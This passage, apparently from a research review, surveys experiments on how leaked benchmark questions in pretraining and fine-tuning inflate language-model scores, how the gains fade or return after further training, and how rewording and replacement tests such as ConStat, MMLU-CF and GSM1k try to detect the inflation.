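Bordt and colleagues also tested how leaked questions affect partly trained copies of OLMo, this time reporting results for each benchmark. They inserted every question from HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and the easier half of ARC into the training data four times. Average accuracy immediately rose by 17 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 points in the 1-billion-parameter model.

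They then continued training the larger model for 25,000 steps, about 13% of its remaining training, and the average gain shrank by 87%. On WinoGrande and ARC, accuracy no longer differed significantly from the uncontaminated model's, while about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. The smaller model forgot faster, losing 96% of its average gain in 1% of its remaining training. The two models' forgetting curves matched closely when the researchers allowed the larger one 5.9 times as many tokens, which is the ratio of their sizes.

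HellaSwag and PIQA also had unusually large gaps in the surveys. The wording of their answers might explain those gaps, but it cannot explain a jump immediately after a deliberate leak. The remaining 2 points are less certain, because if the baseline was the model's accuracy before the leak, ordinary improvement during the extra training could account for some of them. WinoGrande's standard validation set has only 1,267 questions, compared with HellaSwag's 10,042, so a similar gain on WinoGrande could easily have gone undetected. WinoGrande also tests common sense, so these results aren't evidence that common-sense questions are generally harder to forget. The experiment did not include MMLU.

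### A longer run with the same questions

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the pooled experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, as one of ten experiments they ran during the same training runs to save computing time. They spread copies of questions from the same seven benchmarks throughout training. Their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, but their main contamination results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

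Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The model of similar size that trained on only the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text gained about 16 points from four copies and 43 from 144. The two models used different training data and question formats, but the much smaller gains in the first model fit the earlier finding that additional clean text weakens the effect of contamination.

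In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted questions only during the second Chinchilla of training. Five Chinchillas later, questions with 144 copies still had a small but statistically significant advantage, so even long training may not remove the effect of heavy contamination. Questions with four copies also had a significant advantage, but those with 12 and 36 copies did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Random assignment makes such differences less likely but cannot eliminate them.

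### Mathematics needs many more copies

Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter and more compute-intensive design for MATH, training a separate model for each number of copies. Their models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and each was trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which included between zero and 3,162 copies of the test. With ten or fewer copies, scores stayed close to those of models that had not seen the test. At around 100 copies, they rose steeply, almost to the maximum.

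A hundred copies of the MATH test is a lot of contamination for models this small. The test contains about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies would make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's. A public web crawl is unlikely to contain such a high proportion of one test.

In Bordt and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, 12 copies of the test questions raised a 350-million-parameter model's accuracy by 25 points, while ten copies of MATH did almost nothing for a model of about the same size. The answer format is probably a major reason, because a faint memory can be enough to choose the right option but not to write out a whole solution. But the models also trained on different text, and the MATH problems were much harder for them.

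The leak affected the models in ways that their scores didn't show. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured test loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct solutions. They fitted a curve to the results for clean models to estimate the lowest loss that clean training could reach with unlimited computing power. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than this, even with only one copy of the test in their training data. Extrapolating so far from such small models is risky, but a model can evidently retain some information about a leaked solution without being able to reproduce it.

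TriviaQA, like MATH, requires a written answer, so a larger gain on HellaSwag could be due to its easier multiple-choice format rather than a difference between facts and common sense. Format should matter less for TriviaQA than for MATH, though, because most trivia answers are only a few words long.

As in the multiple-choice experiments, more clean text weakened the effect of the MATH leak. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text while keeping the number of copies fixed. The extra training lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, because they were forgetting the solutions. It began to hurt at 32 copies for the smallest model and at one copy for a model with 93 million parameters.

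The collapse on reworded and renumbered problems suggests the gain did not come from a broad improvement in mathematical ability. A small improvement could have gone undetected, though, because even the clean models solved almost none of the altered problems.

### Post-training can bring the gain back

A leak that seems harmless after pretraining can still affect the finished model. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started with Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. They trained each on another 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K test and of MBPP, a coding test, inserted into the first 2 billion. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model the same way but without the test questions.

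The contaminated models' scores jumped soon after the leak, especially on MBPP. By the end of the remaining 23 billion tokens, the contaminated and clean models scored similarly. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on problems from the benchmarks' separate training sets. They used two methods: training the models to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded them for correct answers.

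In almost every case, the contaminated model finished more than 2 points ahead of its clean counterpart, and the lead reached 4 points for the smallest Qwen model. These differences are modest, given that chance alone could move the difference between two models by nearly 4 points either way on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. But the gap widened across several models and both benchmarks, which is better evidence than any one result.

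Some of the gain after reinforcement learning may have been real ability. The contaminated models also did better on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, another coding test. Remembering the original GSM8K problems might help with GSMPlus, but it would not explain the gain on HumanEval. Models that learned by imitating solutions showed almost no such benefit on either test. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the leaked questions may have served partly as high-quality training data in exactly the format the tests used.

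Post-training may weaken a model's memory of leaked test questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on MATH's separate training set reduced test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but increased it for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have lost memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems.

The forgetting experiments tested models before post-training, so a leaked fact that appeared forgotten might also become easier to retrieve afterward. It is unknown whether this happens with facts, because Kocyigit and Yildirim tested only mathematics and coding.

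### Comparisons at equal exposure

Experiments that compared factual and common-sense questions at equal exposure do not establish which kind gains more. The pooled experiments gave both kinds the same number of copies but did not separate their scores. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), an early study by Jiang, Liu and colleagues of mostly 124-million-parameter models, included MMLU. Schaeffer and colleagues list its other benchmarks as SST-2, which tests sentiment classification of film reviews, the reading test SQuAD, and a set of news articles. These three do not test common sense or multi-step reasoning, so the study cannot answer the question either.

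The most useful evidence comes from the *Hubble* experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a single copy of the test questions in the pretraining data raised scores on PopQA, a factual benchmark. This suggests that a model can retain a fact from one leaked question. It does not show that contamination raises factual scores as much as common-sense scores, and PopQA's answer format differs from that of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark.

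Bordt and Pawelczyk also ran a short experiment on a partly trained OLMo-2 model with about 1 billion parameters. They leaked one benchmark at a time, inserting each question four times over 100 training steps. The ten benchmarks included MMLU, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. They tested the model immediately afterwards, so the results show how quickly it learned the questions rather than how long it remembered them. Although every question was inserted four times, the leaked MMLU questions made up about 2% of the training text during the experiment, compared with 0.06% for WinoGrande.

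The test was designed to find links between benchmarks, and it found some carry-over. Training on the easier half of ARC raised accuracy on the harder half by 6.2 points. In the pooled experiments, however, leaked questions did not improve accuracy on the questions held back. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% on those, while the same model trained without leaks scored 55.5%. The pooled experiments had removed near-duplicates, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that carry-over comes from similar questions appearing in different benchmarks. If so, leaked common-sense questions may help with other common-sense questions mainly when the two closely resemble each other. The short test also measured accuracy before the model had time to forget, which could explain some of the difference.

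The controlled experiments are another reason to be cautious about the surveys. Within the same mix of questions, increasing the number of copies from four to 12 roughly doubled the gain for most models after one Chinchilla, and later training could erase the gain. The 4.5-point difference between Llama-2 70B's gaps on HellaSwag and MMLU could therefore have arisen because the HellaSwag questions appeared more often or later in training, even if the model memorizes both kinds of question equally well.

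## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on test questions or close copies?

Fine-tuning a model on the test questions can raise its MMLU score to 100%. Because this exposure is heavy and comes late in training, it is a poor guide to the effect of a stray web page that contains test questions. But it shows which differences between benchmarks remain after a model has trained thoroughly on every leaked question, and whether the model also improves on questions that did not leak.

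### Reworded copies of the test

Fine-tuning a model on MMLU questions can raise its MMLU score by more than 30 points, even when the questions are reworded. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a strong language model to reword the test questions of MMLU, GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. In one GSM8K problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". If a text search still matched the new version to the original, the model reworded the question again. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the reworded MMLU and GSM8K questions, and CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, on the reworded HumanEval problems.

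The table shows the percentage of original test questions that the models with 13 billion parameters got right.

| Fine-tuned on | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 54.8 | 28.7 | 36.0 |
| Reworded test questions | 85.9 | 95.3 | 81.1 |
| Exact test questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The scores in the middle row are close to those of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They imply a retention of about 0.69 on MMLU, 0.70 on HumanEval and 0.93 on GSM8K.

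The model scored lower on MMLU because it had trouble recognising reworded questions, not because it had trouble storing facts, since it answered every question correctly after training on exact copies. For MMLU, the researchers also swapped abbreviations for full terms and changed the format of large numbers, whereas the problem about the ducks kept its names and quantities. When they reworded only the MMLU questions and kept the four options unchanged, the score rose from 85.9% to 89.9%. It reached 93.7% when they translated only the questions into Chinese, so the model may have relied partly on recognising the options. Even with both in Chinese, it scored 80.9% on the English test.

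Some of the MMLU gain may come from practice at multiple-choice questions rather than from leaked answers, since the model went through the reworded test 16 times. The study included no common-sense benchmark, so we cannot tell from it whether HellaSwag scores would have risen more.

A model can learn a real fact from a leaked factual question. One MMLU question asks what meat goes in a traditional Reuben sandwich (corned beef), and a model that learns the answer from a reworded copy knows that fact. But a model that memorises the answer to a word problem about a duck owner's earnings has learned nothing about arithmetic. The MMLU score is still misleading, because the test's 14,042 questions are meant to sample a much larger set of facts, which the model did not get to study in advance.

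Yang and colleagues found a reworded version of the sandwich question in FLAN, a widely used collection of fine-tuning data. The part of FLAN they searched contained close copies of 76 MMLU test questions (0.5%). MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics training problems, contained close copies of 769 of MATH's 5,000 test problems (15.4%). CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained copies of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%). The datasets were built for different purposes, so these rates are only roughly comparable. But developers fine-tune heavily on mathematics and code, and reasoning benchmarks may be more inflated at this stage simply because more of their questions appear in the fine-tuning data.

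### Memorised questions that models still get wrong

A model can memorise a leaked question without learning to answer it. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) trained four models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 7B) on questions from MMLU and HellaSwag. For each model and benchmark, they picked 600 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and whose text it predicted unusually poorly, so it was less likely to have seen them before. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten passes and held back the rest.

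The researchers wanted to compare ways of detecting leaks, not to measure gains in accuracy. In their preferred method, they ask the model to write out a question's answer options, and flag the question if the model reproduces any of them. On HellaSwag, this separated the planted questions from the others almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which account for both misses and false alarms) of 96% to 100%. On MMLU, the F1 scores were 82% to 88%. The difference is weak evidence that models memorise common-sense questions more readily than facts, because a model can produce MMLU's stock answer options without having seen the question, as in Xu and colleagues' test. The researchers also warn against comparing scores across benchmarks.

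Hidayat and colleagues report that the models sometimes answered the planted questions incorrectly. To illustrate this, they applied the same detection method to released models, without planting any questions, and checked the models' accuracy on the MMLU questions it flagged. The table compares that accuracy with each model's accuracy on all of MMLU.

| Model | Flagged questions, % correct | All of MMLU, % correct |
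|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.7 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.1 | 43.2 |

The three smaller models did worse on the questions they had supposedly memorised. The researchers suggest that this is because a model learns during training to predict the text of a question, including any wrong options, but on the test it has to rank the options against each other. Memorising all four options makes them all familiar, which does not help the model pick one. The released models may also have seen some questions without an answer key (input-only contamination).

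False alarms probably explain part of the result too. The method flagged more questions in Moral Scenarios than in any other MMLU subject, and every question there has the same four options. If small models do poorly on that subject, their accuracy on flagged questions will be low whether or not the questions leaked.

The researchers also made a cleaned version of MMLU by removing 6,547 questions, each of which the detector had flagged for at least one model that also answered it correctly. The seven models they tested scored 2.4 to 5.1 points lower on this version. Removing questions because models got them right lowers scores even without a leak, so these drops don't measure inflation. When the researchers removed flagged questions regardless of the answers, some models' scores went up.

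### Expert science and competition mathematics

GPQA allows a closer comparison between knowledge and reasoning in newer models. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its hardest subset has 198 questions. It tests reasoning as well as factual knowledge. To answer one question, the solver has to know what each reagent does in three successive chemical reactions, then work through the steps to find how many carbon atoms are in the final product.

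In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to teach it to reason at length. They trained one version on 15,000 clean examples. They trained another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question in six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. They trained a third on 1.2 million clean examples. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

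| Benchmark | Questions | 15,000 clean | With leaked tests | Gain from leak | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| GPQA | 198 | 41.7 | 59.1 | 17.4 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 10.8 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 7.7 | 63.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

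GPQA gained about as much as AIME 2025 and more than the other four benchmarks, which all test mathematics. It also had less room to improve than AIME 2025, so its implied retention is slightly higher (0.30 compared with 0.23). This is some evidence against the idea that knowledge questions gain less. However, the AIME 2025 gain is only five or six problems, and a model can choose one of GPQA's four options with a weaker memory than it needs to write out an AIME answer.

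The last column is perhaps more informative. On both AIME tests, training on 80 times as many clean examples raised the score far more than the leak did. On GPQA, the leak raised the score more than all the extra clean data did. We would expect this if practice at reasoning helps a model solve new competition problems but can't supply a missing fact about chemistry. But Minerva Math, a test of quantitative reasoning, shows the same pattern as GPQA, so a need for specific facts can't be the only explanation.

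The ranking changed when Wang and colleagues leaked only half of each benchmark. They took four models that could already reason at length and trained them for seven passes on only the leaked half. GPQA scores rose by an average of 5.9 points and AIME 2025 scores by 13.4. A half leak should favour AIME like this if training on leaked mathematics problems also helps with the unleaked ones, and training on leaked science questions does not. But one of the four, the model from the "15,000 clean" column, gained 11.7 points on AIME 2025 but only 1.3 on AIME 2024. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, too few to settle whether leaks carry over.

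### Gains on questions that did not leak

In a larger test, gains from fine-tuning carried over completely to untrained questions on one reasoning benchmark, but much less on two others. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, the coding test MBPP, and 250 long murder mysteries from MuSR. They trained the model on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of the questions, such as a new MuSR story written around the same underlying clues. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote reasoned solutions for the MuSR training questions.

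The table shows the percentage correct. Where the researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, it gives the range.

| Training questions | Before training | Trained-on half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
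| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by just over 21 points on questions it had never seen, almost exactly as much as on those it had trained on. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on unseen questions. A computer program generated the underlying logic of every mystery, so the stories share a structure, and the model presumably learned how to work through it. The skill didn't carry over to TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, where accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%, so the contamination was what *ConStat* calls benchmark-specific.

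When carry-over is this strong, comparing the two halves would miss almost all of the inflation. The gap between the clean and contaminated halves would be 0.6 points and the estimated performance gain 0.3 points, while the true inflation, measured against the model before training, would be more than 21 points.

The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised scores by 16.6 points on the half used for training but only 2.4 on the other half, which looks more like ordinary memorisation. With semantic duplicates, the gains were 8.7 and 7.2 points. But the original model's scores on the two halves already differed by about 6 points, so the 7.2-point gain could be largely noise. Training on the semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval by nearly 12 points, so the model may have become somewhat better at programming in general.

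On ZebraLogic, only exact copies helped much, and the "unseen" half was not really new to the model. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. Some of the 6.5-point gain on the "unseen" half could come from fine-tuning reviving the model's earlier memory of those puzzles.

The leaks in these experiments were far more concentrated than they would be in normal training, so the researchers also tested a smaller one. They replaced 5% of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set with semantic duplicates of half of the MuSR questions, four for each question. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the leaked half and 54.4% on the other half, compared with 50.0% for a model trained only on clean data, so most of the gain was specific to the leaked questions. Qwen3 8B scored 65.6% on the leaked half and 52.0% on the other, compared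 with 53.6% after clean training. At least on MuSR, contamination therefore seems to have to be heavier than this for the full gain to carry over to questions that weren't leaked.

Even the smaller dose may be unrealistically high for MuSR. The researchers based it on how often they found semantic duplicates of MBPP problems, which are simple exercises that many programmers have posted in some form. They found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries in the Olmo 3 data they searched.

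Spiesberger and colleagues did not train on a factual benchmark, so their results show only half of the contrast needed to support the carry-over explanation. The closest evidence for facts comes from Lewis and colleagues, who found that BART answered almost no TriviaQA questions correctly unless the fine-tuning data had included the question or its answer. Fine-tuning on many trivia questions clearly did not teach it the answers to others. Repeating the MuSR design with TriviaQA would test this properly, because it would compare the same model before and after training. If the usual explanation is right, accuracy should rise greatly on the half of the questions used for training and hardly at all on the other half.

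### Practice with the question format

A model can also score higher on a factual benchmark without seeing any of its questions, by practising the format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and describes it as legitimate or at least unavoidable. Developers do it, for example, when they add question-and-answer data to pretraining or choose training data by how much it improves benchmark scores.

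The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models often use more computing power, so they fitted a curve that allows for it:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point on the logarithmic scale at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how quickly accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

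They then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it. The material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests. In a separate experiment, training the older models once on this material raised their scores by an average of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Llama 2 is one of these older models, so practice with the format could account for several of the 31 points it gained from training on reworded MMLU questions, but probably not for most of them.

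The advantage of newer models on HellaSwag and ARC depends heavily on the format. With the usual scoring on the full text of each answer, newer models had almost no advantage. The researchers then recast both tests in MMLU's format, with lettered options, and recast MMLU to be scored on the full text of each answer.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage, full-text scoring | Newer models' advantage, lettered options |
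|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

Newer models' advantage on the lettered versions of ARC and HellaSwag shrank to about 1 point after fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU mainly because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they know more or have memorised the test.

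The case against memorisation is good but not conclusive. A WikiHow page that contains a HellaSwag scene has no lettered options, so it is hard to see how training on it would help only with the lettered version. But a leaked copy of MMLU might well include the letters, and so could help more with that format. A leak that helped older and newer models equally would also not show up in the comparison. The results are averages for models from 2024 and earlier, and do not rule out heavy contamination in a particular model.

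Practice with the question format helps a model across a factual benchmark, even if learning one fact does not help with another. The Pythia models, for instance, did no better than guessing on MMLU before the extra practice, but afterwards did about as well as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models trained with similar computing power. This effect also makes comparisons between MMLU and HellaSwag harder to interpret, since researchers usually score the two differently. A model that can't connect an answer with its letter will get little benefit from a leaked MMLU question, even if it has memorised the fact.

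## Do scores hold up when the questions are reworded or replaced?

If contamination inflates knowledge scores less than other scores, knowledge scores should fall less when researchers reword or replace the questions. The results are mixed. *ConStat* applied the same test to 46 models on four benchmarks and found clear signs of inflation in some models on GSM8K, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC, but in none on MMLU. However, in an experiment with deliberate leaks, rewording the questions lowered a model's score by nearly twice as many points on MMLU as on GSM8K.

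A model that learned a fact from a leaked question keeps its advantage when the question is reworded, but not when a question about a different fact replaces it. A small drop after rewording is therefore weak evidence that the original knowledge score was accurate.

### The same test on four benchmarks

*ConStat* compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a similar "reference" benchmark. The researchers use other models to correct for any difference in difficulty:

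1. They test 20 models from well-known developers on both benchmarks, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. They rank the scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank, so the lowest score on one goes with the lowest on the other.
3. They fit a smooth curve through these pairs. The curve converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original.

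For the model under test, they then calculate

estimated inflation = actual score − score expected from the reference benchmark.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The researchers repeat the calculation many times with random samples of the questions and the reference models to see how easily chance could produce such a result.

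They used GPT-4 Turbo to make two reference versions of each benchmark, one with the original questions reworded and one with about 1,000 new questions in the same style. To check the method, they fine-tuned small models on half of each benchmark and treated the difference in scores between the two halves as the true inflation. The estimates from the new questions closely matched that difference (r² = 0.94).

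Testing with reworded questions missed much more of the inflation than testing with new ones. A Llama 2 model trained on half of GSM8K had a true inflation of 79 points. The estimate was 83 points with new questions and 40 with reworded ones. When the researchers instead trained the model on reworded copies, the true inflation was 50 points, but the estimate from the rewording test was −7.

None of the 46 released models showed clear inflation on any benchmark when the questions were only reworded. The table gives the results with new questions. It counts a model only if chance would produce an inflation estimate as large as that model's less than 1% of the time.

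| Benchmark | Models with clear inflation | Largest estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6 | 8.3 |
| ARC | 3 | 6.6 |
| HellaSwag | 3 | 6.5 |
| MMLU | 0 | 4.0 |

This is some of the best evidence that knowledge scores are less inflated, but it is weaker than it looks because the six GSM8K cases aren't all independent. Three are leaderboard models with almost identical scores, which are probably closely related, and two more are successive versions of Mistral 7B. That leaves about three independent cases, the same number as on ARC and HellaSwag.

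The MMLU estimates are also less precise than those for HellaSwag. Llama 3 70B's estimate was larger on MMLU (3.4 points) than on HellaSwag (2.9), but the MMLU figure was much more likely to be due to chance. The HellaSwag estimate was higher than the MMLU estimate for only 19 of the 46 models.

The choice of subjects matters too. To save computing time, the researchers used only the first 15 of MMLU's 57 subjects alphabetically, from abstract algebra to electrical engineering. None of them is in the humanities, where Meta found its largest gap for Llama-2 70B, and several mostly test calculation.

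The method's most serious limitation is that it measures inflation only relative to other models. If leaked MMLU questions had added 10 points to every model's score, those points would be built into the curve and the estimated inflation would be zero. This is a real possibility, since MMLU questions are widely available online. The absence of clear cases on MMLU therefore shows only that no model's score was clearly more inflated than the others.

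### Rewording after a deliberate leak

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, proposed rewording questions a model may have seen before, during testing, so that researchers could keep using leaked benchmarks. Their program uses the Min-K method to guess which questions those are and has GPT-4 rewrite them. It then checks the new versions and rewrites any it still flags, up to three times. For GSM8K, GPT-4 changes the story but keeps the numbers and the calculation. For MMLU, it substitutes synonyms but keeps proper nouns and numbers.

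To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of the GSM8K and MMLU test questions. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The MMLU figures for leaked questions come from a sample of 850.

| Model and questions | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 12.6 | 45.7 |
| After the leak, leaked questions | 40.1 | 87.5 |
| After the leak, suspicious questions reworded | 30.9 | 70.9 |
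| After the leak, all leaked questions reworded | 28.8 | 61.3 |
| After the leak, questions that did not leak | 18.6 | 53.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report that rewording the suspicious questions lowered accuracy by 22.9% of the starting score on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU. These relative falls are similar, but the fall in percentage points was larger on MMLU (16.6) than on GSM8K (9.2).

The leak also raised accuracy more on MMLU, where it was 33.9 points higher on leaked questions than on the others, compared with 21.5 points on GSM8K. These gaps imply a retention of about 0.73 for MMLU and 0.26 for GSM8K. Rewording every leaked question removed 77% of the gap on MMLU and 53% on GSM8K. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a model only has to pick a letter on MMLU but has to write out a solution on GSM8K. The GSM8K rewrites also kept the original answers, so a memorised calculation could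 still help.

The researchers then reworded every question for two released models. Phi-3-mini lost 6.8 points on GSM8K and 11.5 on MMLU, while Mistral 7B lost 2.0 and 10.1. Both models lost more on MMLU, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge scores were less inflated than reasoning scores.

Contamination may not be the whole reason. To check that the rewriting had not changed the difficulty, the researchers tested the original Llama 2 on the questions they had rewritten for its contaminated copy. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points, which is reassuring, but a stronger model may be more sensitive to small losses of meaning. Mistral's starting score of 76.8% on the MMLU sample is also strangely high, given that *ConStat* measured 58% on its own selection of MMLU questions.

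### New and reworded knowledge questions

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a replacement for MMLU from multiple-choice questions found on more than 1,000 websites. They kept 10,000 questions private and published another 10,000 of similar difficulty. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones have probably leaked into its training data.

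GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the private set, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 86.3% to 68.8%. Zhao and colleagues present the lower scores as a sign that the new benchmark is harder and free of contamination, but their breakdown suggests difficulty explains most of the drop.

They had deliberately chosen harder questions, because GPT-4o rated nearly a third of MMLU below level 4 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 9. On the new questions in their original wording, GPT-4o scored 79.8%, so 8.2 of the 14.6 points had gone before any rewriting. The researchers then applied three rules in turn:

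- Rewording the question lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.2 points.
- Shuffling the options lowered it by another 0.7.
- Replacing a random option with "None of the other choices", in about half of the questions, lowered it by 4.5.

The last rule makes the test harder even for a model that has never seen the questions, because when the rule removes the correct option, the model has to reject all three remaining answers. The first two rules should not change the difficulty much, and together they lowered scores by 1.9 points for GPT-4o, 2.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. These questions came from public websites, so the models could have seen the originals, but the models' scores hardly depended on the wording.

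*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, an audit of MMLU from March 2026, found larger drops in scores. The audit covered 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. It counted a question as contaminated if web search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By this test, 13.8% were contaminated.

They then tested six models on 100 other MMLU questions in three forms: the original, a paraphrase, and an indirect version that described the main people or things instead of naming them. GPT-4o wrote the new versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The indirect wording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, compared with 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history.

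The results by subject are fragile because each subject has only about 17 questions, so a fall of 19.8 points means that each model missed about three more questions on average. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives an average fall of 11.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.0 points in its breakdown by model. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests a problem with how the researchers ran the model or read its answers.

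The link to contamination is weak as well. The audit connects the fall in law scores to a high rate of leaks in accounting, and the fall in ethics scores to a high rate in philosophy. Its list of the 15 most contaminated subjects includes elementary mathematics but neither professional law nor moral scenarios, the two subjects whose scores fell most.

GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, perhaps because it had written the paraphrases. The audit also estimates that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 points to MMLU scores, depending on the category. It calculated this gain by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing scores on clean and contaminated questions.

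### A reworded common-sense test

Rewording a common-sense benchmark lowered scores by more than the audit's average for MMLU, but leaks do not seem to have been the cause. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's public validation questions, in which a model chooses between two ways to fill a blank. They used language models to generate candidate paraphrases, picked the best one for each question, and corrected many by hand. All ten of the main models they tested scored 6 to 12 points lower on the paraphrases. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%.

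Gevers and colleagues also looked for leaks in the training data of two other model families. They found no complete WinoGrande questions in Pythia's data, yet the largest Pythia model's score still fell from 63% to 52% when the questions were reworded. For Llama 1, they searched a public dataset as a stand-in for the training data and found 22 questions, or 1.7% of the set. Memorising all 22 could have added at most 1.7 points to a model's score, and the Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on them. They conclude that memorisation had a minimal effect.

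A change in scoring method, rather than the rewording, may explain much of the fall in scores. On the original questions, Gevers and colleagues put each candidate in the blank and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the rest of the sentence. The paraphrases moved the blank to the end, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. They think the new method measures the ability better.

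Memorisation may matter more for WinoGrande's predecessor, the Winograd Schema Challenge, much of which appears in public training sets. Paraphrasing a sample of 100 of its questions lowered the ten models' scores by 18 to 32 points. Paraphrasing 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, lowered Llama 2 70B's score by only 9 points, compared with 22 on the older test. These results fit the idea that leaks can strongly inflate a common-sense score, although the samples are small.

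### Newly written arithmetic problems

The best-known replacement test for reasoning is GSM1k, which Scale AI created to imitate GSM8K and introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Scale AI matched the problems to GSM8K on how often people solved them, how many steps they took and how large the answers were, and kept them private to stop them from leaking. Many models of the time did markedly worse on the new problems and showed signs of having memorised the old ones.

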